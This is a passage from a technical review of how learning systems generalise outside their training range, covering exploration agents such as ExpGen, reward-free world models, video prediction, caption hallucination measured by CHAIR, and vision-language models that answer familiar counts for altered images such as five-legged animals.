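A policy that explores well but ignores the goal can still be useful as part of a larger agent. The epistemic POMDP implies that an agent on an unfamiliar level should sometimes gather information before pursuing the goal. When LEEP's policies disagree, the agent acts more randomly. ExpGen, the combined agent that Zisselman's group built, uses the trained exploration policy instead.

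ExpGen has ten policies that learned from the game's reward, starting from different random weights, and one that learned to explore. In Maze, it makes a move if at least six of the ten policies choose it. Otherwise the exploration policy acts for a few moves, and then the ten policies choose again, perhaps from a place where they agree. The number of exploratory moves is random because with a fixed number the agent could get stuck going back and forth between two squares.

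The table gives average scores on new levels after training on 200 levels. IDAAC trains a network to ignore features that should not affect its choices.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 |

A solved maze is worth 10 points, so ExpGen's score of 8.3 means it solved 83% of the new mazes. When random moves replaced the explorer and the ten policies stayed the same, the score fell to 6.2. Most of the gain over PPO therefore came from skilful exploration, and little came from using ten policies. A single agent trained on a weighted sum of the bonus and the reward did better than PPO but worse than ExpGen.

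Ignoring irrelevant details such as colour helps in BigFish and Plunder, and IDAAC did far better there. In Maze, ignoring details is not enough, as another experiment from the same study illustrates. The researchers hid the walls and the cheese, so that the agent could see only its own position and had hardly any misleading details left to ignore. They trained an agent with memory on 128 such mazes. It solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it did about as well as an untrained policy. It had apparently learned to recognise each training maze by the walls it bumped into and then follow a memorised route.

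The researchers tuned the required level of agreement separately for each game. In five games they required agreement from only one policy out of ten, which in effect switches the explorer off. ExpGen is also not reward-free, since ten of its eleven networks learned from reward. It explores by acting, which is harmless in a maze but, the researchers warn, could be disastrous where a wrong move does damage.

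### One dataset, many objectives

An exploring agent and a reward-seeking agent see different things during training, because each goes where its objective leads. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this difference by training copies of one network on one fixed dataset. The data were 10 million recorded steps from 50 Atari games, and only the training objective changed. The objectives fall into four families:

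- Image objectives use single frames. One method, for example, hides most of a frame and trains the network to fill it in.
- Video objectives use the order of frames as well, for instance by training the network to match a frame with one that comes shortly after it.
- Action objectives add the recorded joystick moves. They include copying the moves, predicting what follows from them, and working out which move led from one frame to the next.
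- Reward objectives add the score, and train the network to estimate future reward or to choose moves that lead to a given total.

After this pretraining, the researchers froze the main part of the network, replaced its final layers with untrained ones, and trained those on one game at a time. In one version, the new layers learned to copy an expert agent's play from 50,000 frames, and in the other, they learned from the game's score over 50,000 steps of practice. The test games were the original 50, ten others with similar tasks (such as Pong and Assault), and five with new kinds of task (such as arithmetic in BasicMath and stacking coloured tiles in Klax).

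The table averages the methods in each family. A score of 0 is the level of random play. For familiar and related games, 1 is the level of a fully trained DQN, but for new games it is the level of a different agent with much less training. The "new" columns therefore cannot be compared with the others, and their higher scores do not mean that the networks did better on those games.

| Pretraining | Copying: familiar | Copying: related | Copying: new | Practice: familiar | Practice: related | Practice: new |
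|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen random weights) | -0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Images | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Video | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Actions | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Rewards | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that learning about reward helps most in familiar games and loses its advantage as the task changes, while learning from images and video helps everywhere. The copying results fit this fairly well, since reward objectives did best in familiar games and video objectives did best in new ones.

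The practice results fit this pattern less well. All four families scored 0.09 or 0.10 in new games, and the best single method in related games was a reward-based one, at 0.18. The copying results for new games are also less clear-cut than the averages suggest. The best video method scored 0.54, but a method that works out the move between two frames scored 0.53, and one reward-based method scored 0.49.

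Five games are weak evidence for the claim about new tasks, and two of them add little. In Othello, even the network without pretraining outscored the agent used as the standard. In Klax, the best pretrained network scored 67 points, while that agent scored 2,125. The summary score excludes the top and bottom quarters of results, so it depends mostly on the other three games.

In an appendix experiment, however, the reward-based methods again performed best when 21 of the familiar games were switched to different built-in modes, which change things like the colour or shape of objects. Having learned about the reward therefore seems to be an advantage when only the task's appearance changes.

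This study provides little evidence about fallbacks, because the researchers trained each network on the test game before scoring it. A network with new final layers has no trained behavior to repeat. By contrast, the DQN that stood still in altered Amidar and the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin kept all their trained weights. Kim's group measured how much earlier learning helped a network pick up a game quickly, not how the network first responded to it.

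The video networks also depended on reward indirectly, because their recordings came from a DQN while it was learning from the score, so reward determined what they watched. When the researchers used only the more skilled play, the networks improved in familiar games but gained little in the others. Skilled play in Atari is repetitive, and the researchers suggest that the narrower range of scenes hurt generalisation. If so, the variety of the data may matter as much as the training objective.

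In Montezuma's Revenge, where reward is sparse, every network scored zero, whatever its pretraining and whether it then copied a DQN or practised. The copying result means little, since the DQN also scores zero. But the practice result shows that none of the pretraining methods was enough for a network to find a rare reward in 50,000 steps.

### World models and the choice of training environments

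An agent can also build a world model while it explores without reward. When it is later given a task, it practises on episodes imagined by the model and needs no more experience of the real environment. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) asked which environments such an agent should explore if it must later cope with all of them.

Their criterion extends regret, the reward that a policy misses. The earlier method that moved the cheese had to know the reward to measure it. Without a known reward, the researchers define the best world model as

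$$W^*=\arg\min_W\ \max_{\theta,R}\ \text{Regret}\left(\hat\pi^*_{\theta,R},\ \mathcal{P}^R_\theta\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is a setting of the environment, such as the steepness of the ground, and $R$ is any reward function. $\mathcal{P}^R_\theta$ is the real environment with that setting and reward, and $\hat\pi^*_{\theta,R}$ is the policy that performs best inside the world model $W$. The formula gives the world model with the smallest worst-case regret across all environments and tasks. This objective is called reward-free minimax regret.

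Nobody can check every possible reward, so they proved a bound that does not mention reward:

$$\text{Regret}\le\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{TV}(\hat T,T)\right].$$

The last term is the average error of the predicted dynamics $\hat T$ compared with the true dynamics $T$, measured along the path of an explorer that seeks out the largest errors. TV, or total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $\hat T$ and $T$ assign to any event. The bound assumes that the network's summary of what it has seen keeps all the relevant information, and that training inside the world model finds the best policy for that model.

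The bound is a weak guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 100, but the bound multiplies the average error by 39,600, so it is informative only if that error is below about 0.25%. It is useful mainly as a reason to reduce the world model's error in whichever environment that error is largest.

The WAKER method trains several predictors, treats their disagreement as an estimate of the error in each environment, and sends the explorer mostly to environments where they disagree most. The tests used images from four simulated domains. In two of them, a legged robot (Walker or Hopper) moves over uneven ground, and in the other two, a ball or a car pushes coloured blocks into place.

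The upper half of the table gives the average of the worst 10 results out of 100 randomly chosen environments. The lower half gives average results, over several tasks, in environments with either one more block or steeper ground than any training environment. The results in the first three columns come from an explorer that seeks out situations where the predictors disagree, and those in the last column come from random moves.

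| Test | WAKER | Random choice of environment | Hardest environment only | WAKER with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, sorting blocks | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Car, sorting blocks | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Walker, walking | 818 | 749 | 543 | 244 |
| Hopper, hopping | 342 | 279 | 223 | 9 |
| Ball, extra block | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Car, extra block | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
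| Walker, steeper ground | 660 | 603 | 665 | 448 |
| Hopper, steeper ground | 322 | 260 | 297 | 22 |

WAKER beat a random choice of environments in all eight rows. Training only in the hardest environment did fairly well on steeper ground, which resembles that environment, but badly across the full range.

The last column shows the largest effect. With random moves, the hopping robot learned almost nothing useful, even when WAKER chose its environments. A robot that moves at random falls over and stays down, so its world model presumably never learns to predict hopping. The best and worst results in this table both come from reward-free training, and the difference between them is due to the quality of the exploration.

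All the world models in the comparison trained without reward, so the study does not show whether a reward would have helped or hurt. It is good evidence, though, that a reward-free agent copes better outside its training range if it has gathered experience where its predictions were poor. The changes tested were also modest. A fourth or fifth block follows the same rules as the others, and steeper ground extends the range of slopes the agent had already experienced.

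### Which pretraining studies of 2026 change the environment?

Most of the 2026 work described earlier on forward-backward representations and related methods changes the reward after training but keeps the environment the same. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) is an exception because it tests new goals, rules and room layouts, though the agent receives a grid of symbols instead of pixels.

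The method, called ULEE, has the agent practise on goals that the training program finds. One policy searches each environment for states that will be hard to reach. A second network predicts how often the main policy would fail to reach them even after several attempts, and the program picks goals with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%. The main policy isn't told the goal and has to discover it over a series of episodes, using its memory of what it has tried and which actions earned a reward. The reward comes from the program's goals in pretraining and from the real task in testing.

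For testing, Pappalardo held back 100,000 of a million combinations of goals, rules and objects. Within 20 episodes, ULEE reached more than twice as many of the new goals as either random behaviour or DIAYN, an older reward-free method that learns a set of distinguishable skills. By the thirtieth episode, its average return was as much as three times its starting level. But in two of the three sets of environments, it received no reward on 60% of the tasks.

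These combinations come from the same generator as the training ones, so standard grid puzzles are a more demanding test. After 20 episodes of adaptation, ULEE averaged 0.75 on a door-unlocking puzzle, compared with 0.03 for random moves. On a puzzle with a locked room, ULEE averaged 0.01.

The scores depended heavily on how the program defined a goal. In the version above, a goal was a particular count of each kind of object in the grid. When Pappalardo defined a goal as an exact arrangement of the grid, including the agent's position, the score on the door puzzle fell to 0.02, while the score for crossing a large empty room rose from 0.23 to 0.53. A designer who leaves out the task's reward still has to decide what counts as an achievement, and this choice affects which new tasks the agent can handle.

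The ULEE experiments also include a rare comparison with learning from reward alone. When networks were trained on rewarded tasks for up to five billion steps, one that started from ULEE's pretraining did better on held-out tasks than one that started from scratch. That step count excludes the pretraining, which itself ran for up to five billion steps. The result therefore shows that training without reward helps later training with reward, but not which of the two is the better use of a fixed amount of experience.

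Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, work partly from pixels and deal directly with sparse reward. Their method, ROVER, prepares a policy that will be likely to stumble on a reward wherever someone later places it. For an environment with a limited number of states, it minimises

$$\sum_x d^\pi(x)^2,$$

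where $d^\pi(x)$ is the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $x$. With four rooms, a policy that divides its time equally scores 0.25, and one that spends 70% of its time in the first room and 10% in each of the others scores 0.52. In simple navigation tasks, ROVER covered the space more evenly than standard reward-free methods and gave a better start for finding sparse rewards. The problem it sets out to solve is a new reward under unchanged dynamics, so it does not bear on changed environments.

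ROVER plans with a learned model of the dynamics, whose predictions shrink towards zero in situations unlike any in the data. This resembles the fading signal that may lie behind reversion, but here the mathematics makes the cause clear. The model builds each prediction by adding up contributions from similar examples, so without such examples the prediction is close to zero. Because the method looks for small values, it treated these empty predictions as excellent coverage, a problem the researchers had to overcome. In a deliberately harsh test, where the model kept only the latest batch of data, the policy moved back and forth over the first few rooms.

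The researchers fixed this by adding an imaginary state, called a sink, with a penalty attached. When the model has no relevant data, it predicts that the agent will end up in the sink. With this change, the policy expanded into new rooms while still covering the old ones. The model still makes a default prediction for unfamiliar inputs, but that prediction now means "unknown", and the planner can treat it accordingly.

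### Predicting video outside the trained range

A network that learns to predict video gets no reward and chooses no actions. If reward were the main cause of fallbacks, such a network should be largely free of them. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of learning. This is a different group from the Kang and colleagues who studied reversion.

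The researchers generated videos of simple moving shapes with a physics simulator, so they knew exactly what the networks had trained on and what the right continuation was. One set showed a ball moving at constant speed, and others showed two balls colliding or a ball falling along a curve. The networks received the first few frames and generated the rest, and the researchers measured the speed of the balls in the generated frames.

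The predictions were nearly perfect for sizes and speeds within the trained range, and they improved with more data and larger networks. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large or more, and neither more data nor larger networks helped much. A network that had learned constant motion, one of the simplest physical laws, would have predicted the motion of a faster ball as well as that of a slow one.

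When the researchers trained a network only on fast balls and then showed it a slow one, the ball in the generated video sped up. If the training videos included balls moving in both directions, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round and moved left. The researchers conclude that the networks imitate the closest training case instead of applying a general rule. An image classifier does something similar when it assigns an image to its nearest category.

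Tests also showed which features determine what is "closest" for these networks. A network trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. When tests set one feature against another, colour had the strongest influence, followed by size, speed and then shape. Shape and speed affect an object's motion more than colour does, so the networks were matching by the wrong features.

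Wider variety in training did help with new combinations of familiar parts. In a further test, the researchers used scenes built from several kinds of object and held some combinations out of training. When the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that obviously broke the laws of physics fell from 67% to 10%. Variety also helped the agents in CoinRun and WAKER, whereas more examples of the same kind did not help with speeds outside the training range.

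These networks were fairly small and had been trained only on coloured shapes, so they may be a poor guide to models trained on a large part of the world's video. Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Saman Motamed and colleagues released in 2025, tests such models on filmed scenes of events such as collisions and flowing liquids. A score of 100% means the generated continuation is as close to the real one as a second recording of the same event. The best model at the time scored about 30%. OpenAI's Sora scored about 10%, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. Much stronger models have appeared since.

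Later in 2025, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Veo 3 on a wide range of visual puzzles in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. One puzzle required the model to turn a picture of a maze into a video of a dot moving to the exit. Given ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor. Nobody had trained it specifically for this task, but its training videos are not public, so we cannot tell whether it extended a general skill to something unfamiliar or had already been trained on many animated mazes. Tests that are certainly outside the training range, as the coloured balls were, are hard to find for models this broad.

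What the network has to predict may also matter. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) studied V-JEPA, which trains on ordinary videos by predicting a condensed description of the missing parts rather than their pixels. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and checked which one it predicted worse. On one set of computer-generated clips, V-JEPA picked out the impossible one 98% of the time, while a model that predicted pixels was close to the 50% expected by chance. On a set of filmed scenes, V-JEPA was right only 62% of the time. Both models learned without any reward, so reward can't explain the large difference on the first set. The choice of what to predict is a likely explanation.

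## Captioning and vision-language models tested on unusual images

The beach captions from 2015 suggested that captioning networks rely on stock phrases. Researchers first measured this reliance by checking captions for objects that were not in the picture. More recently they have used counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one feature changed, such as a dog with five legs, so that the usual answer is wrong.

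### Captions that name absent objects

One network described a photograph as "a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised a score called CHAIR to measure how often this happens. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions naming an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

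A program searches each caption for 80 kinds of everyday object, treating synonyms such as "player" and "person" as the same. It then checks whether people outlined each object in the image or mentioned it in their own captions. It needs both sources because people leave objects out of their captions, and the people who drew the outlines marked dining tables but not coffee tables.

The caption above names a woman, a phone and a bench, but the image contains no bench. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is therefore 1/3, and the caption counts as an error for $\text{CHAIR}_s$. Another network wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, which was correct. Yet CIDEr, a standard measure of word overlap with human captions, gave the bench caption 0.87 and the correct one 0.54. This supports the earlier suspicion that such measures score stock phrases too highly.

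On ordinary test photographs, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, depending on the network. The rate usually rose when the test photographs contained pairs of objects that had never appeared together in the training captions. The TopDown network's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. When the researchers kept some objects out of training entirely, it reached 12.1%.

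The absent object was most often a dining table, typically mentioned after the words "sitting" or "top". To test whether common word sequences caused these errors, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more networks. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the previous words alone. When a captioning network described a plate of broccoli, it also mentioned a fork. "Fork" was the word network's top prediction at that point, but the image network had not predicted a fork.

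The researchers then simplified TopDown step by step, partly by removing its information about where things were in the image. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 10.8% to as much as 25.7%. Versions that made more of these errors also tended to make errors that matched the word predictor's guesses. This fits the earlier prediction that a captioning network falls back on stock sentences when it loses information from the image. There were only five versions, but they came from a single design, so they are better evidence than a comparison of unrelated networks.

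All the networks in the table first learned by copying human captions. The same study compares them with versions also trained with reinforcement learning to raise the CIDEr score of their captions.

| Network | Absent objects after copying | Absent objects after training for CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 8.4% | 13.6% |
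| TopDown-BB | 8.3% | 10.4% |

Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr scores of all five networks, but the three that had made the fewest errors now made more. This is probably because CIDEr hardly penalises naming an absent object if the rest of the caption matches. In contrast, training a network to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones lowered its error rate from 10.7% to 8.2%. So reward can strengthen or weaken a fallback, depending on what the reward measures.

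CHAIR does not measure whether a caption gets colours, numbers or actions right, and a network could get a perfect score by naming one obvious object in each picture.

### New combinations and altered captions

In 2019, Mitja Nikolaus and colleagues tested more directly how captioning networks handle new combinations of familiar concepts. A network might train on white cats and black dogs, for example, and then have to describe a black cat. The leading networks of the time did poorly, even though each word was familiar. A network that also learned to match sentences with images did considerably better, because it could write several captions and pick the one that best fitted the picture. Part of the problem was therefore how the network chose between a common phrase and a less common one that suited the image better.

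In 2021, Ali Furkan Biten and colleagues got captioning networks to name fewer absent objects by changing the training captions. They swapped object names so that unusual pairs, such as a clock and a beach, came up more often. The method needed no new photographs. However, the networks also depended less on visual features than before, so a lower hallucination score does not necessarily mean that a network makes better use of the picture.

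### Animals with an extra leg

Researchers can ask a vision-language model directly about the feature they have changed in an image. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* with five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

To make the animal pictures, the researchers had one model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each from the side and then add a leg. They kept only pictures in which the legs were easy to count, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They edited car and shoe logos similarly, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. For the other groups, they wrote programs that drew flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, each with a small change. The last group contained grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours.

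The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Many earlier tests included the wrong answer in the question, so it was hard to tell whether the image or the wording had misled the model. All five models answered every question about the unaltered animals, logos, flags and boards correctly. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the main test.

| Images | Accuracy |
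|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.13% |
| Flags | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.44% |
| Average of the seven groups | 17.05% |

The illusions raise the average because their questions have yes-or-no answers and half of the images are unaltered. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 23.74%. The other six groups average 11.4%.

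About 75.70% of all answers matched the familiar one, which is two legs for a bird and four for a dog. A model that had fully reverted to a blind guess would give the same number for both. It seems more likely that the model assigns the animal to the nearest familiar category, such as a dog, and then answers as it would for an ordinary dog.

The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on the original images and 25.11% on the altered ones, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. But the right answer was "yes" for every original image and "no" for every altered one, so a bias toward "yes" would produce a similar result. The counting questions are therefore better evidence.

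### Removing the background

Vo and colleagues suspected that the surroundings helped the models recognise the subject and so triggered the familiar answer. They removed the surroundings from the photographs of animals and logos, and used programs to remove or greatly change the surroundings in the drawn images. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

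This is a large effect for a change that leaves the counted feature in place. Removing the trigger reduced familiar answers by about 41 percentage points but raised accuracy by only 21, so other wrong answers must have replaced many of them, and the models were still not good at counting.

Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image helped only slightly. Showing them examples of altered animals didn't help, and some models' answers questioned the examples. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another two to six points.

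Nobody had trained a model on these particular grid patterns, yet 43.45% of answers about the odd cell fit the pattern of the surrounding cells. A model can apparently pick up an expectation from one part of an image, rather than from training, and wrongly apply it to another.

### Pairs that differ only in a number

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger and cleaner test with 554 pairs of images. Both images in a pair show the same subject from the same angle, but one has an unusual number of some part, such as six wheels on a car or four ears on a rabbit. The researchers checked every pair by hand and regenerated those in which the count was unclear.

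The study tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both released commercially in mid-2026. Each question had four options, among them the true count and the usual one. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while human accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.5%.

The models chose the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and one of the other two wrong options for 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with an expected 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. High accuracy on ordinary images did not predict success on altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images (96.9%) but got 47.5% on altered ones, where Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model, got 64.6%.

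Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual count for about 65% of images with a part removed, such as a three-legged dog, but for only 22% to 36% of images with parts added. A missing leg is harder to notice than an extra tail because only an empty space contradicts the expected count.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried four ways of weakening the expectation. The table gives the average change on altered images, in percentage points.

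| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Usual count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 | -4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | -4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 | -3.2 |
| Direct more attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | -4.0 |

Warning the models that counts might be unrealistic and telling them to count only what they saw raised their average to just 53.8%. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. The models therefore default to two legs even without the word "parrot", because they can recognise the bird from the picture.

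The fourth change works inside the network. A transformer divides an image into pieces and uses attention weights to decide how much each piece contributes to the next word. The researchers multiplied the weights of the pieces containing the counted parts by two or three in some of the network's attention units, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. If those pieces had 10% of the attention, tripling their weight would give them

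$$\frac{3\times 0.10}{3\times 0.10+0.90}=25\%.$$

In some settings, the researchers also hid the rest of the image from those units. All 14 models improved without being given new information, so the models must have been underusing what they already had. But the researchers had to mark the right parts by hand, and they reported the best of 12 settings for each model. A practical system would have to find the parts itself and would probably improve less.

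Blurring helped much less here than removing the background did in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and different images, and many of Vo's images were drawings whose surroundings a program could change completely. In CounterCount, the parts left sharp often reveal the subject; a feathered leg, for example, is enough to suggest a bird.

### Errors beyond counting

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called PriVE-Bench, which covers counting as well as missing object parts, altered fashion logos, everyday objects with unusual features such as the wrong colour, and brain scans. To alter a scan, the researchers replaced the tumour area with the same area from a different type of MRI scan of the same patient. The model had to notice that the replaced area did not match the rest of the scan.

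For each question, they defined the correct answer and the answer that follows the prior, which is what a model would expect before taking the picture into account. They counted anything else, such as an unclear reply, as "other". The table gives averages over eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Domain | Correct, original image | Correct, altered image | Follows the prior, altered image | Other, altered image |
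|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object parts | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% | 3.9% |
| Counting | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% | 5.1% |
| Fashion | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 2.1% |
| Everyday objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% | 0.6% |
| Brain scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% | 6.2% |

In every domain, most errors matched the prior, and models rarely gave an unclear answer. Accuracy dropped most on counting, but the problem also extends to tasks that involve no counting. The brain scans provide the weakest evidence, because models got only about half of the questions right even on the unaltered scans.

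These figures probably overstate how often the error would occur in normal use. To make the test harder, the researchers stated the usual expectation in the prompt before asking about the picture. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could.

Showing the original and altered images side by side helped seven of the eight models. It raised average accuracy by 12.1 points for counting, where the two images are easy to compare, but lowered it by 17.4 points for missing object parts. Sun and colleagues suggest that showing the complete object may have strengthened the expectation that the part was there.

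### Newer models and enlarged views

Scores from early 2025 are no longer a guide to what the best models can do. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, published these results for newer models on the benchmark that Vo and colleagues had created:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high setting | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high setting | 73.5 |
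| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |
| Seed2.0 Lite, later version | 80.6 |

Even the lowest of these scores is more than twice the 2025 average of 17.05%, and the highest is more than four times that average. Scores also differ widely between companies' models, and general ability alone does not determine them. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of mathematical problems with pictures, but 31 points lower on the altered images.

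The improvement may not carry over fully to new images. The benchmark has been public since 2025, so later models could have trained on its images or similar ones. On CounterCount's newer images, Sonnet 5 still missed more than half of the altered counts, and GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open models. However, Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for this test, and both models might have done better with it.

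Informal tests of later models gave mixed results. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models had failed a year earlier, although their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's. *Fable Falls On Its Face*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, described a test with a picture of a six-digit hand. Fable 5 counted the digits correctly at every effort level, and Claude Opus 5 pointed out the extra finger. A model called Sol got the hand wrong, then right when its user told it to count systematically. AGI Friday repeated this three times with the same result. An error rate can't be estimated from one image, but Sol's correction suggests that a model may be able to count the fingers yet not do so unless asked.

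In the tests by Vo and colleagues, giving o4-mini tools to crop or enlarge images raised its accuracy only from 23.18% to 25.08%. The model used the tools for fewer than a third of the questions and usually answered immediately. Its accuracy kept rising the longer it worked with the tools. Without tools, models' accuracy rose to about 40% as they reasoned for longer, then declined. Part of that decline may occur because harder questions tend to prompt longer reasoning.

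Sun and colleagues supplied the enlarged view themselves, so the models no longer chose whether to use a tool. Adding it beside the full image raised accuracy by 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.2 points for GPT-5, but lowered it by an average of 3.0 points for the six open models. One of these, InternVL3.5-38B, followed the prior slightly less often when given a cropped view, but its accuracy fell by 5.7 points because it gave more unclear answers.

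Each of these views was centred on the altered feature, so the models did not have to find it. The gains for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are therefore generous estimates. Both are also well behind the best current models, which may use an enlarged view better or need it less.

### Are the images unclear?

Image generators also tend to produce familiar versions of things. When Vo and colleagues prompted one for an Audi logo with five rings, it often drew the usual four. If such a picture got into the test, a model that answered "four" would be correct but marked wrong. Vo's and Alzahrani's groups therefore checked the generated images by hand. The drawn flags and boards are a further control, because a program sets the exact number of stripes or rows, and the models did badly on those too.

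Tests with people are another way to check whether the images are clear. In Vo's study, people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the questions may have been hard for people as well. People scored 97.5% on CounterCount, which is stronger evidence that its images are clear.

It is less suitable for measuring how much better people are than models. Each human answer was the majority choice of 25 people. If each person were right only 80% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would still be right more than 99% of the time. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten images were altered, so they knew to expect strange pictures. The fairest comparison is with models that had received the warning, which averaged 53.8%. That is so far below the human score that voting seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

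### Is counting simply hard?

The perfect scores on ordinary pictures do not show that the models can count, because a model that knows how many legs a dog has can answer without counting, so CounterCount mostly uses small numbers. Accuracy on altered images still fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, so difficulty with counting explains some of the errors.

Miscounting alone does not explain why the errors cluster on the usual number, because it should have spread them more evenly over the wrong options. The PriVE-Bench errors over missing parts and unusual colours also involve no large counts.

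Vo and colleagues also tested whether the information reaches the model at all. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing component, and it scored 95.26% on the leg-counting task. They presumably used open models, since the internals of the five main ones are not public. Given this score, an extra leg is probably not too small or faint to detect in general. The error seems to arise later, when the model uses the image information to produce an answer.

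Training can help with that step. Models trained to count, including Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% on the same benchmark, about twice the score of the five main models but still low.

### Is the usual answer the sensible one?

Expectations are useful because most dogs have four legs. Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and that a model reads the number of legs correctly 95% of the time but otherwise confuses four with five. If it reads five, the probability that the dog really has five is

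$$\frac{0.0001\times 0.95}{0.0001\times 0.95+0.9999\times 0.05}\approx 0.2\%.$$

Answering "four" would be right 99.8% of the time. Giving the usual answer even when the image seems to show something else may therefore make a model more accurate on ordinary photographs, though it lowers the model's score on a benchmark full of five-legged dogs.

The warning in CounterCount tests this defence by stating that the usual odds no longer apply. If even one picture in ten were altered, the same calculation would give a 68% chance that the dog had five legs, so the model should answer five. A model that weighed the odds sensibly should therefore have changed many of its answers after the warning. On average, the 16 models gained only 4.3 points, and their accuracy on ordinary images changed little.

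## Robots tested under small changes of scene and instruction

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually make one by training a vision-language model further on recordings of robots. Like vision-language models, VLAs tend to repeat what was right in training, but the resulting error is a wrong movement instead of a wrong sentence. They often neglect the instruction rather than the image.

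### Learning by copying

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual training method. A person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and a network learns to reproduce the movements. This is imitation learning, and it is reward-free because training uses no task score.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenVLA, an open model with about seven billion parameters. It first learns from more than 970,000 recordings of various robots, then from demonstrations of the tasks it will perform. The model divides each component of a movement, such as how far the hand moves sideways, into 256 levels and treats each level as a word, so it can predict the next movement as a language model predicts the next word. Newer models such as OpenVLA-OFT and Pi0 output a short series of movements directly.

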